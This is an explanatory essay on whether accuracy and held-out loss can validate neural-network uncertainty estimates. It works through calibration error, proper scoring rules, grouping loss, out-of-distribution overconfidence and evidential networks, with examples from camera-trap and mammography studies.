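# Whether benchmark accuracy can validate uncertainty estimates in neural models

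## What are uncertainty estimates, and what would it mean to validate them by accuracy?

An uncertainty estimate is any number a machine-learning model gives to indicate how much to doubt its prediction. For example, an image classifier returns a label and a probability for that label, and a low probability is meant to signal that the label may be wrong. People use these numbers to decide when to act on an answer and when to check it. Before then, developers have normally measured the model's accuracy, which is how often its answers are right on held-out data (labelled examples kept out of training). Validating uncertainty estimates by accuracy would mean treating a high score as a reason to trust the estimates as well as the answers.

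In wildlife ecology, for example, motion-triggered cameras produce millions of pictures that someone has to label. *Automatically identifying, counting, and describing wild animals in camera-trap images* (Norouzzadeh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2017) describes nine neural networks trained on the archive of Snapshot Serengeti, a project with 225 cameras in a Tanzanian national park and 3.2 million images covering 48 species. The average of the networks' predictions gave the right species for 94.9% of the images in an expert-labelled test set, compared with 96.6% for volunteers. To match the volunteers, the team kept the networks' label only when the top species had a probability of at least 43%, and left the remaining images for a person to label. Under this rule, the networks can label 97.2% of the animal pictures at the volunteers' accuracy. The team estimated that this rule, together with another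 network to discard empty frames, would save 8.4 years of full-time labelling, but had not yet checked that estimate in practice.

The networks misclassify 5.1% of the test images. About 3.3% of all images are both misclassified and above the threshold, so the 43% rule sends roughly a third of the mistakes to a person and lets the rest through. This result is useful, if modest, but it covers only Serengeti pictures, and the networks' 94.9% accuracy doesn't guarantee that the threshold would work in another park.

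### Scoring the answers and scoring the confidence

Accuracy is the share of test cases on which the model's top answer is right. It ignores the probability behind the answer, so a correct "zebra" at 51% counts for as much as one at 99.9%. Held-out loss does use the probability. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true label $y_i$ of each input $x_i$:

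$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(y_i \mid x_i)$$

A probability of 0.9 on the true label costs 0.11 and a probability of 0.01 costs 4.6, so a few confident mistakes can dominate the average. (Cross-entropy, log loss and negative log-likelihood are other names for this quantity.) The Brier score is a gentler relative. For one input with $K$ classes it is

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(t_k - p_k)^2$$

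where $t_k$ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. Loss and Brier score are both proper scoring rules, a term that Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, define as follows: on average, a model gets the best possible score if and only if its probabilities equal the true ones.

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Of the predictions made at 80%, 80% should be right. A single image can't show whether that holds, so the usual measure pools them. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts $N$ predictions into $M$ bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin $b_m$, and weights the gaps by bin size:

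$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|b_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\,\text{acc}(b_m)-\text{conf}(b_m)\,\bigr|$$

Suppose 600 of 1,000 images fall in a bin with 95% confidence and 90% accuracy, and the other 400 fall in a bin where both are 70%. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.05, or 3%. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) caution in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* that the result depends somewhat on how one draws the bins. Confidence scores can also be useless even when the ECE is low. About 75% of the Serengeti pictures are empty, so a detector that returned "empty, 75%" for every picture would have an ECE near zero, but its scores would not help anyone choose which pictures to check.

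AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well an uncertainty score ranks cases. It is the probability that the score places a random member of one group above a random member of another, and 0.5 is chance. It measures error ranking when the groups are right and wrong predictions, and detection of unfamiliar inputs when the groups are familiar and unfamiliar inputs. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a model can have a perfect AUROC even if its probabilities are all far too high. *Uncertainty Calibration of Multi-Label Bird Sound Classifiers* (2025) treats good ranking and good calibration as separate requirements for reliable decisions.

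The Serengeti rule is an instance of selective prediction, in which a model answers only when its confidence passes a threshold. The share of cases it answers is its coverage, and raising the threshold normally lowers coverage and raises accuracy. The Radiological Society of North America's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* describes a retrospective study in which Dutch researchers tried the same idea on 41,469 mammograms. The AI alone read the 38% of exams for which its uncertainty score was low, and two radiologists read each of the others. Cancer detection and recall rates stayed about the same. The AI separated cancers from healthy exams with an AUROC of 0.96 in the group it read alone and 0.87 in the rest, so it was more reliable on the exams with low uncertainty scores.

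When probabilities are badly calibrated there is a cheap repair called temperature scaling. A classifier first computes a raw score, or logit, $z_k$ for each class, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides every logit by a single number $T$ before that step:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_{j} e^{z_j/T}}$$

A temperature $T$ above 1 lowers the top probability, and a $T$ below 1 raises it. The developer picks $T$ on labelled data after training. Dussert, Chamaillé-Jammes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond accuracy*, tried this on five camera-trap classifiers and found that the best $T$ was generally above 1, a sign of overconfidence. One shared temperature cut ECE by 38% on average. They chose that temperature on the same three test sets they used to measure ECE, so the figure probably overstates the improvement. Changing $T$ never changes the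 order of the classes, so each network's accuracy stayed the same while its calibration changed.

### Noise and ignorance

A prediction can be uncertain for two reasons. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the outcome or the measurement itself. For example, a blurred brown shape at dusk may be a wildebeest or a buffalo, and more training pictures won't settle which. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge, as with a sharp picture of an animal that rarely appears in the training set. More pictures of that animal would reduce this uncertainty.

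The division between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on the set-up. *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning & Deep Learning* (Fakour, Mosleh and Ramezani, 2024) gives the example of two classes that overlap when the model has only one feature. Adding a second feature separates the classes, which lowers aleatoric uncertainty, but it also leaves more empty space between the data points, which raises epistemic uncertainty. Gillis and Trappenberg call the split a modelling convention for this reason.

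A common summary of total uncertainty is entropy, $H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$, which is highest when the probabilities are even. Entropy alone can't separate noise from ignorance. With $M$ models and their average prediction $\bar p$, one can divide it:

$$H(\bar p) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m) + I$$

The first term on the right is the average entropy of the individual models and stands for the aleatoric part. The remainder $I$, the mutual information between the prediction and the choice of model, comes from disagreement between the models and stands for the epistemic part. For example, if two models both give a picture 50% wildebeest and 50% buffalo, all the entropy is in the first term. If one gives 100% wildebeest and the other 100% buffalo, the average prediction is still 50/50, but all the entropy is in $I$. The method separates the two parts less well between these extremes.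 Gillis and Trappenberg note that $I$ can stay low when the models spread their probabilities widely but in different ways.

### How the main methods produce an estimate

The simplest estimate is softmax confidence, the top probability from a single network, which requires no extra computation. But the probabilities must add up to 1 over the classes in the training set, so a network trained only on cats and dogs must split all the probability between them even when the picture shows a cactus. In Fakour and colleagues' illustration, the network assigns the cactus image a probability of 85% for one of the two classes.

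Lakshminarayanan and colleagues proposed deep ensembles, which consist of several networks (commonly five) trained on the same data from different random starting weights. The user averages the networks' probabilities and treats disagreement between them as a sign of uncertainty. Gillis and Trappenberg describe ensembles as the de facto gold standard, though each added network requires more computation.

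Monte Carlo dropout gets several predictions from one network. Dropout switches off a random fraction of the network's units during training. Monte Carlo dropout keeps it on when making predictions, so repeated runs on the same image give different answers, and the spread of those answers is the uncertainty estimate. The estimate tends to be too small for inputs far from the training data, and it depends on the dropout rate, which also controls how closely the network can fit that data.

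A Bayesian neural network replaces each fixed weight with a probability distribution. Training updates a prior distribution into a posterior, and the network predicts by averaging over the posterior. Nobody can compute that average exactly for networks of useful size. The common approximations cover weights near a single solution, which is the usual explanation for why ensembles have beaten them in benchmarks.

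Evidential networks need only one run to estimate uncertainty. They output the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over possible sets of class probabilities. A small total of "evidence" in those parameters is interpreted as ignorance. The basic version tends to be overconfident on inputs far from the training data.

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, and with the usual choices its predictions become less certain farther from the training examples. The spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process (SNGP) replaces a network's last layer with an approximate Gaussian process. It also constrains the earlier layers so that inputs that start far apart stay roughly far apart when they reach the last layer.

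### Familiar and unfamiliar inputs

In-distribution data come from the same source as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) data come from a different one. Under covariate shift, the inputs change but the classes stay the same. *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks* (Gawlikowski, Njieutcheu Tassi and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of plants, which look very different after rain and after a drought. A new type of camera might cause covariate shift for the Serengeti networks. Under semantic shift, the data include classes that the model has no label for, as when a network that classifies cats and dogs receives a picture of a bird.

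Under covariate shift, a right answer still exists, so researchers can label the shifted data and measure accuracy, loss and calibration again. Accuracy is always zero under semantic shift because every answer available to the model is wrong, so they can only measure whether the uncertainty estimate rises.

Researchers also grade OOD data by how closely they resemble the training data. An antelope species missing from the Serengeti list would be near-OOD, and a photograph of a computer keyboard would be far-OOD. Near-OOD inputs are generally harder to flag, though the boundary between the two is a matter of judgement.

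### Accuracy as an acceptance test

An expert can confirm that a picture shows a zebra, but nobody can look up whether 70% was the right degree of confidence for that picture. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues say that uncertainty estimates are hard to evaluate because this ground truth is missing. One can check calibration only over groups of predictions, and checking the estimates on unfamiliar inputs requires someone to collect such inputs and guess which kinds the model will be given.

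Developers already report accuracy and loss because they use them to choose between models and decide when to stop training. Dussert and colleagues stopped training according to validation accuracy even though they were studying calibration. Using these metrics to judge uncertainty estimates too has some basis. Loss is a proper scoring rule, and in the benchmarks that Gillis and Trappenberg review, deep ensembles did better than approximate Bayesian methods on accuracy, calibration and out-of-distribution detection.

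Validating an uncertainty estimate by accuracy or loss means using that metric as an acceptance test. The pass mark is fixed in advance, and a pass counts as grounds to rely on the estimate. Such a test can err by passing a bad estimate or failing a good one. In breast screening, if a bad estimate passes, the model confidently dismisses some cancers that no radiologist sees. If a good estimate fails, radiologists keep reading exams they could have left to the model. These errors differ greatly in severity, and a sensible pass mark depends on how harmful each one is.

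Accuracy can be a very weak test here. The Dutch data contained 366 cancers, so a model that called every exam normal would have been 99.1% accurate. *TRUST* (2026), a framework for AI in breast screening, instead uses an exact binomial confidence procedure to examine the cancer rate among the exams that the AI dismisses. For example, if the true rate were 1 in 1,000, the chance of finding no cancer in 3,000 dismissed exams would be 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or about 5%. Finding none would therefore rule out any higher rate with 95% confidence.

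Using accuracy in place of a direct test of uncertainty estimates could rest on any of three claims. The strongest is that accuracy is sufficient, so that any model that is accurate enough also has trustworthy uncertainty estimates. A single accurate model with bad confidence estimates disproves this as a general rule, though how common such models are still matters. Whether accuracy is sufficient may also depend on what the estimate is for, because an estimate that does well at one of calibration, error ranking and detecting unfamiliar inputs may do poorly at the others.

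A different claim is that accuracy is necessary, so that an inaccurate model can't have a good uncertainty estimate. The Serengeti networks give some reason to doubt this. When counting animals, the ensemble was right on only 63.1% of images. But on the 44.5% of images where its confidence was at least 79%, it was right 90% of the time, as often as the volunteers. (The team chose the threshold to reach 90%, so accuracy on new images might be slightly lower.) Rejecting the ensemble for its low overall accuracy would have meant discarding a clearly useful confidence score.

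The most modest claim is that more accurate models tend to have better uncertainty estimates. Dussert and colleagues found this pattern in their five classifiers on test sets from the Pyrenees, the Alps and Portugal. Five models are weak evidence for a trend, especially when one of them, a lightweight network, had an ECE of 34% on the Portuguese images. On the same images, the best model had less than half the ECE of the runner-up (2.4% against 5.0%), though it was only slightly more accurate. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues call calibration "an orthogonal concern to accuracy", meaning that a network can have either without the other. This is compatible with a correlation across models, which allows plenty of exceptions. But whoever sets the threshold for handing over to a person has to judge one particular model, which may be an exception.

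## What can accuracy and loss show about a model's probabilities?

Five camera-trap classifiers can't settle how closely calibration follows accuracy in practice, but arithmetic alone settles what accuracy can show in principle. Temperature scaling multiplies all the logits by the same positive number, $a = 1/T$, which changes the confidence and leaves every answer alone. With two classes, the top probability depends only on $a$ and the gap $g$ between the two logits:

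$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-ag}}$$

A very small $a$ brings the confidence of every prediction close to 50%, and a very large $a$ brings it close to 100%. Changing $a$ can therefore repair or ruin calibration without affecting accuracy.

Suppose a test set has 100 cases and two classes, and Model A gets 80 cases right. It gives its answer a probability of 0.80 every time, so it is perfectly calibrated. Multiplying its logits by about 3.3 produces Model B, which gives the same answers with a probability of 0.99. B is still 80% accurate, but its ECE is 0.19. Kumar, Ma and colleagues (2022) use the same construction in *Calibrated ensembles can mitigate accuracy tradeoffs under distribution shift* and explain why training pushes real networks towards overconfidence like B's. A network large enough to memorise its training set can keep lowering its training loss by scaling up its weights, which also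 makes it more confident.

An acceptance test based on accuracy can miss a large calibration error. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) measured an expected calibration error (ECE) of 16.53% for a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. Rescaling the network's logits by a single temperature reduced the ECE to 1.26% without changing its accuracy.

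Accuracy provides a limited check on a model's confidence. A calibrated model's average confidence must equal its accuracy, so an average of 0.99 with an accuracy of 80% shows that Model B is miscalibrated. But a model can pass this check even if it is more confident on harder cases. For example, a model with 80% accuracy that gave 0.95 to its hardest 40 cases and 0.70 to its easiest 60 would have an average confidence of 0.80.

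High accuracy also limits how overconfident a model can be on average. Singh, Bay and colleagues (2021) point out in *On Deep Neural Network Calibration by Regularization and Its Impact on Refinement* that if confidence exceeds accuracy in every bin, ECE equals average confidence minus accuracy. In that case, ECE can't exceed the error rate. Guo and colleagues' two best-calibrated test cases are consistent with this. Both had an ECE below 1% and very low error (1.98% and 2.97%), so the ratio of ECE to error was much the same as on their other datasets. But the limit applies to the average over all cases. A model that is 99% accurate can still be almost certain every time it is wrong, which is when a warning would be useful.

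### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule $S(p, y)$ assigns a penalty to the predicted probabilities $p$ when the outcome is $y$. If the true probabilities are $q$, the expected penalty is

$$s(p,q) = \sum_k q_k\, S(p,k)$$

Loss and the Brier score are strictly proper, meaning that $q$ alone has the lowest expected penalty. If other predictions can tie with $q$ but not beat it, the rule is proper but not strictly proper. Some natural-looking rules are not even proper. Suppose the penalty is 1 minus the probability given to the true label, and the true probability of rain is 0.8. A forecaster who reports 0.8 has an expected penalty of 0.32, while one who claims to be certain of rain has an expected penalty of 0.20. According to the survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021), Brier mentioned when he proposed his score that nobody could game it in this way.

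The error rate is a proper but not strictly proper score. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2020) explains that, for a two-way event, it depends only on whether the predicted probability falls on the correct side of one half. If the true probability is 0.8, then predictions of 0.51, 0.80 and 0.99 all have an expected error rate of 20%. Their expected log losses are 0.681, 0.500 and 0.929, and only the true probability gives the minimum. Loss can therefore distinguish between models with the same accuracy.

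Two more models with 80% accuracy show what goes into that number. Model C separates easy cases from hard ones. It gives 0.95 to 60 cases, of which 57 are right, and 0.575 to the other 40, of which 23 are right. Model D makes the same split but is overconfident in both groups, giving 0.99 and 0.65. (The losses are long-run values that assume these proportions are exact. In a real sample of 100 cases the loss of C would have a standard error of about 0.06.)

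| Model | Confidence | Loss | Calibration error | Refinement error | ECE | Error ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 on all | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.99 on all | 0.929 | 0.429 | 0.500 | 0.19 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.95 or 0.575 | 0.392 | 0 | 0.392 | 0 | 0.78 |
| D | 0.99 or 0.65 | 0.421 | 0.030 | 0.392 | 0.054 | 0.78 |

The fourth and fifth columns add up to the loss, apart from rounding. Let $c$ stand for the actual frequencies of the classes among all inputs that receive the same prediction $p$. Then

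$$\text{expected loss} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,[\mathrm{KL}(c\,\|\,p)]}_{\text{calibration error}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,[H(c)]}_{\text{refinement error}}$$

Here $H$ is entropy, and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $\mathrm{KL}(c\,\|\,p) = \sum_k c_k \log (c_k/p_k)$ measures how far $p$ is from $c$ and is zero only when they are equal. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) interprets calibration error as the loss that the best possible relabelling of the model's probabilities would remove, and refinement error as the loss that would remain. For Model D, a single temperature of 1.58 changes the two confidences to 0.948 and 0.597 and brings the loss to 0.392, almost exactly that of Model C. No relabelling can bring Model A's loss that low, because Model A gives every case the same confidence.

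The decomposition began in weather forecasting, where Murphy split the Brier score into uncertainty, resolution and reliability in 1973. DeGroot and Fienberg extended it in the early 1980s to all proper scores for events with two outcomes, and Bröcker's *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) extended it to any finite number of outcomes. In this older form, uncertainty is the penalty for always forecasting the overall frequency, resolution is how much the forecasts reduce that penalty by separating cases, and reliability is the calibration error. For Model C, the uncertainty about whether an answer is right is 0.500 and the resolution is 0.109, which leaves 0.392 after rounding. Model A has no resolution, like the detector that returned "empty, 75%" for every picture.

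### A better loss with worse calibration

Model D has a lower loss than Model A (0.421 against 0.500) but is worse calibrated. Bröcker noted that, in general, one forecast's lack of reliability can outweigh or be outweighed by another's lack of resolution. Someone who chose the model with the lower loss would get one that separates easy and hard cases better but gives probabilities that are too high.

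Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how people use the probabilities. Suppose it costs 1 for a person to check a case and 50 to act on a wrong answer. A user who trusts the stated probabilities should then accept an answer only if its probability is above 0.98. With Model A, they would check all 100 cases at a cost of 100. With Model D, they would accept 60 answers, three of them wrong, and check the other 40, for a total cost of 190. If a wrong answer costs only 10, the threshold falls to 0.90. Model A still costs 100, but Model D now costs 70. So on the same test cases, the model with the lower loss can be better or worse for a user, depending on how much a wrong answer costs them.

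*Classifier Calibration* credits DeGroot and Fienberg with the principle of minimising refinement error subject to calibration. A developer following it would choose C and reject D until someone had recalibrated it. The developer can't apply the principle from the total loss alone, because the total doesn't show how much comes from calibration error and how much from refinement error. Singh and colleagues make this objection to using a single proper score, and illustrate it with hypothetical classifiers that are each about 50% accurate. One has an ECE of 0.06 and an error ranking of 0.77, and another has an ECE of 0.18 and an error ranking of 0.99. The second is poorly calibrated but almost ideal for deciding which answers to hand to a person, once someone has found a suitable threshold.

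The same problem arises within a single training run. Berta and colleagues tracked both parts of the validation loss while training an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a ten-class relative of CIFAR-100. The two parts reached their minimum at different times, so stopping at the lowest validation loss, as developers usually do, minimized neither. They propose stopping when the loss after temperature scaling is lowest and then recalibrating, which gave a lower test loss across several kinds of model and data. Because this requires no extra labels, reporting the raw loss alone is hard to justify.

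### Errors that survive perfect calibration

A model can be perfectly calibrated and still give the wrong probability for every input. Suppose Model C's probabilities are the true ones, so the model's answer has a 95% chance of being correct in 60 cases and a 57.5% chance in the other 40. Both figures are above one half, so no model could do better than 80% accuracy. Model A reaches that limit, but it assigns a probability of 0.80 to all 100 cases, which is too low for the 60 easy ones and too high for the 40 hard ones. Its ECE is zero because these errors cancel when averaged.

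Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, give a medical version. A calibrated classifier assigns a cancer risk of 60% to a group of people, and 60% of them do have cancer. The group could still consist of some people who all have cancer and others of whom only 20% do. The term for this error is grouping loss, because it comes from giving the same score to inputs with different true probabilities. If $q$ stands for the true class probabilities given everything in the input, refinement error splits again:

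$$\mathbb{E}\,[H(c)] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,[\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,c)]}_{\text{grouping loss}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,[H(q)]}_{\text{irreducible noise}}$$

If C is right, Model A has a grouping loss of 0.109, which recalibration can't reduce. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026) explain in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* that recalibration only changes the number attached to each score, while reducing grouping loss requires a score that keeps more of the information in the input.

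Measuring grouping loss directly would require the true probabilities, but Perez-Lebel and colleagues found a way to set a lower bound. They take images to which a network gives similar confidence and use half of them to divide the group into regions, based on the network's internal representation. They then measure accuracy in each region on the other half. If the network gives 70% confidence in two regions but is right 60% of the time in one and 80% in the other, its confidence is too high in the first and too low in the second.

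They applied this to 15 image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They found little or no grouping loss on the ordinary ImageNet validation photographs, but a substantial amount in most of the networks on ImageNet-R, which shows some of the same classes as paintings, toys, tattoos and origami. After recalibration, one network was well calibrated on ImageNet-R overall but strongly overconfident in one region and underconfident in another. A language model that sorted questions by topic showed the same pattern, with grouping loss on topics missing from its training and no sign of it on the others. The method gives only a lower bound on grouping loss, so it may have missed finer differences on the familiar data. Even so, the results suggest that a good calibration score is least informative about individual cases when the data have shifted.

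### What a low loss certifies

Loss includes grouping loss, and this gives it a real advantage over ECE. Putting the two decompositions together and merging the calibration and grouping terms gives

$$\text{expected loss} - \mathbb{E}\,[H(q)] = \mathbb{E}\,[\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)]$$

The loss therefore exceeds the average entropy of the labels by exactly the average divergence of the model's probabilities from the true ones. If the loss equals that entropy, the model's probabilities are right for practically every input from the test distribution. An ECE of zero does not guarantee this, as Model A shows.

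A small excess also limits the average gap between the predicted and true probabilities. With two classes, Pinsker's inequality implies that this gap is at most $\sqrt{\text{excess}/2}$, so an excess of 0.02 limits it to 0.10. If the floor in the example is 0.392, the loss of C, then Model D has an excess of 0.030 and an average gap of at most about 0.12. Its actual average gap is 0.054. Someone who knew the floor could set a pass mark just above it, and any model that passed would have good probabilities on average.

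On real data nobody knows the floor. Each photograph normally comes with one label, which doesn't reveal whether the true probability of that label was 1 or 0.6. Perez-Lebel and colleagues give the example of a classifier with a Brier score of 0.15. Its probabilities could be the best possible, if noise accounts for the whole score, or poor, if there is almost no noise. Model C is in the same position. Its 40 hard cases might be blurred pictures that nobody could identify, in which case its loss of 0.392 is perfect. They might instead be sharp pictures of two species that it confuses, in which case a better model could bring the loss far lower. (Whether any test based on loss can separate this kind of ignorance from noise is a further problem.)

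The floor also changes with the information available to the model. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado describe a feature with two equally common values. The outcome has a 90% chance when the feature has one value and a 10% chance when it has the other. A model that always gives 50% is perfectly calibrated and has a loss of 0.693, which is the best possible result without access to the feature. With access, the floor is 0.325, so more than half of the 0.693 loss is avoidable. A pass mark for loss is also unreliable when carried over from one dataset to another, because the loss partly reflects how hard the task is. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) describes the uncertainty term in the meteorologists' version as an indication of the problem's general difficulty.

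Training a stronger model on the same inputs doesn't reveal the floor either. The floor can't be higher than that model's expected loss, but it may be much lower. Comparing the two models can therefore show that the weaker one has room to improve, but the stronger one may have room to improve too.

A very low loss is the one exception. Entropy can't be negative, so the excess is never larger than the loss itself, and a loss of 0.02 guarantees a small average gap whatever the floor. But each mistake in a two-class problem adds at least 0.693 to the total loss, so a model with an average loss of 0.02 must be right on at least 97% of cases. The guarantee therefore applies only where the labels have almost no noise and the model is almost always right. On a noisy task, even perfect probabilities would give a loss too high for the guarantee.

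Loss is more reliable for comparing models. Two models given the same inputs and tested on the same distribution have the same loss floor, so subtracting one loss from the other cancels the floor and leaves the difference in their average divergence from the true probabilities. Loss is therefore a good way to choose between two candidates, but it doesn't show whether the better one is good enough to use.

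### Averages over the test distribution

Everything said so far about loss holds on average over the distribution that supplied the test cases. If region $r$ of the inputs makes up a share $w_r$ of that distribution and has an average loss of $L_r$, then

$$\text{expected loss} = \sum_r w_r L_r$$

Accuracy is also an average over the test set, so a rare kind of input has little effect on either measure. Suppose 1% of the test pictures come from a night camera, and on these a model is right only half the time while giving every answer a probability of 0.99. On the rest it behaves like Model C. Its overall accuracy is 79.7% and its loss is 0.411, still lower than Model D's, even though it is badly overconfident on night pictures. If night cameras later supply half of the pictures, the same model's loss rises to 1.35.

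Even knowing the lowest achievable loss would do little to rule out large errors in a small region. A model whose average loss is 0.02 above that minimum could be 2 above it in a region containing 1% of the cases, if it had no excess loss elsewhere. In that region, the model could be giving a probability of only 14% to labels that are certain.

Inputs that the test distribution never produces don't affect accuracy or loss. For example, one network might behave like Model C on every input, while another behaves like C on ordinary test pictures but gives a probability of 0.999 to its answer on anything else. The two would have the same accuracy, loss, ECE and error ranking on every possible test set of ordinary pictures, because these measures depend only on the predictions for the test cases. No pass mark on such a test set could therefore accept one network and reject the other.

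This is a point of logic, and it doesn't show that training produces networks of the second kind. Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025), in *Calibrated and uncertain?*, tested whether it does, using synthetic data for which they could calculate the true probabilities. The data points lie on a plane, and the probability that a point belongs to each of two classes depends only on its distance from the centre. They trained four neural methods (two kinds of ensemble, an evidential network and Monte Carlo dropout) and two non-neural Bayesian methods, including a Gaussian process. They trained each neural method 20 times and kept the run with the lowest validation loss.

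All six methods were reasonably well calibrated where most of the data lay. Several were not in the sparse outer part of the test set, but this had little effect on the overall scores. Grefsrud and colleagues observe that measures taken over a whole test set mostly reflect its typical points. In their first dataset, the generating formula places only about 6% of points beyond a radius of 30, where the outer part begins, and fewer than one in 10,000 beyond 80.

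The team then created extra test points at radii of 80 to 120 and of 700 to 1,000. Most of the neural methods gave probabilities close to 1 there, with almost no uncertainty. These networks used ReLU units, and such networks tend to grow more certain far from their data. The Gaussian process gave about 0.5 with high uncertainty. On the ordinary test set, it scored better than many of the other methods in one dataset and worse in the other, so this difference could not be inferred from those scores.

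Near-certainty far from the data can be correct. In the second dataset, the networks' predictions in the outer part of the test set almost matched the true probabilities. The team therefore made another dataset in which the two classes are identical, making the true probability 0.5 everywhere. Far from the data, the ensembles and the dropout network gave probabilities that varied widely with the direction and the training settings. Grefsrud and colleagues warn against generalising beyond their small, two-dimensional problems, and large image classifiers may behave differently. But their networks had passed the usual check on validation loss, and a larger test set of the same kind would hardly have helped, because in the first dataset a million ordinary test points would include about 84 beyond a radius of 80 and practically none beyond 700.

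## Can held-out loss tell ignorance from noise?

A test set with one label per input can't show whether a model's uncertainty comes from noise (aleatoric) or ignorance (epistemic). Take two models of the same coin. Model F assigns probability 1 to the coin being fair. Model U assigns a 50% chance that the coin lands heads 90% of the time and a 50% chance that it lands heads 10% of the time. All of F's uncertainty is aleatoric, while slightly more than half of U's is epistemic (0.368 of 0.693 nats). But U's average prediction is also 50% heads, so both models have a log loss of 0.693 on the next flip, whichever way the coin lands.

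A standard test set is like a large collection of different coins, each flipped once. If an input has true class probabilities $q_k$ and the model's average prediction is $\bar p_k$, then

$$\text{expected loss} = -\sum_k q_k \log \bar p_k$$

The spread of the model's beliefs around $\bar p$ doesn't appear in this formula. An ensemble whose members all give a picture 50% wildebeest and 50% buffalo therefore gets the same loss as one whose members are evenly split between certainty of wildebeest and certainty of buffalo. Adding more pictures makes the estimate of the expected loss more precise, but doesn't measure the spread.

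### Two flips of the same coin

The two models differ in their joint predictions, which give a probability to several labels together. Suppose the coin really lands heads 90% of the time and someone flips it twice.

| Outcome | True probability | Model F | Model U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two heads | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| Heads, then tails | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Tails, then heads | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
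| Two tails | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.41 |

Model F's expected joint loss is 1.386 and Model U's is about 1.16. If the coin were fair, F's loss would still be 1.386 but U's would be 1.65. In both cases, the model that describes the coin better has the lower joint loss.

The difference in loss comes entirely from the second flip. After seeing heads, U raises its probability of another head to 0.82, while F stays at 0.50. The joint loss is the loss on the first flip plus the loss on the second after the model has seen the first, so it measures how well the model would learn from a new label. The gap widens with more flips. Over ten flips of the 90% coin, F's expected loss is 6.93 and U's is about 3.94, of which 3.25 is unavoidable noise.

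More generally, if a model's belief about the coin's bias has mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, its probability of two heads is $\mu^2 + \sigma^2$. A single flip tests only the mean, but a pair also tests the variance because both flips depend on the same unknown bias. Several people's labels for one photograph are like repeated flips of one coin, whereas two photographs of unrelated subjects may reveal little about each other.

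### Training a model to report its ignorance

Evidential networks output second-order distributions (distributions over class probabilities), but developers usually train them on ordinary single labels. In *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) asked whether minimising a loss on such labels can make the reported uncertainty reliable. They required the model's expected uncertainty never to rise, and to fall at some point, as the number of training labels grows. They also required the distribution to shrink to the true probabilities with unlimited labels. Their proofs assume that the data are repeated tosses of one coin, that the loss doesn't change with the amount of data, and that the learner can choose any second-order distribution.

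The simplest such loss averages the ordinary loss of each possible bias over the reported distribution. Log loss and the Brier score are convex, so concentrating the whole distribution on its average never gives a higher loss than spreading it out. After 7 heads in 10 tosses, the best report is complete certainty that the bias is 0.7. It is the same after 700 heads in 1,000, so this loss fails the first requirement.

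Evidential networks normally add a penalty for concentrating the distribution:

$$L(Q,y) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim Q}\,[\ell(\theta,y)] + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,Q_0)$$

Here $Q$ is the reported distribution, $\ell$ is the ordinary loss, $Q_0$ is the uniform distribution and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. Bengs and colleagues prove that the penalized loss fails the first requirement if $\lambda$ is too small and the second if $\lambda$ is too large. They acknowledge that some values of $\lambda$ may lie between their bounds.

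With log loss, a short calculation closes that gap. If a share $h$ of the tosses are heads, the best report is a Beta distribution with parameters $1 + h/\lambda$ and $1 + (1-h)/\lambda$. Someone who started from a uniform prior and used Bayes' rule would hold exactly this belief after $1/\lambda$ tosses. The real number of tosses has dropped out. For a coin that has landed heads half the time, the standard deviation of the reported bias is:

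| Tosses | Bayes' rule | No penalty | $\lambda = 0.01$ | $\lambda = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.139 | 0 | 0.049 | 0.250 |
| 100 | 0.049 | 0 | 0.049 | 0.250 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0005 | 0 | 0.049 | 0.250 |

With $\lambda = 0.01$, the report is too certain after ten tosses and far too uncertain after a million.

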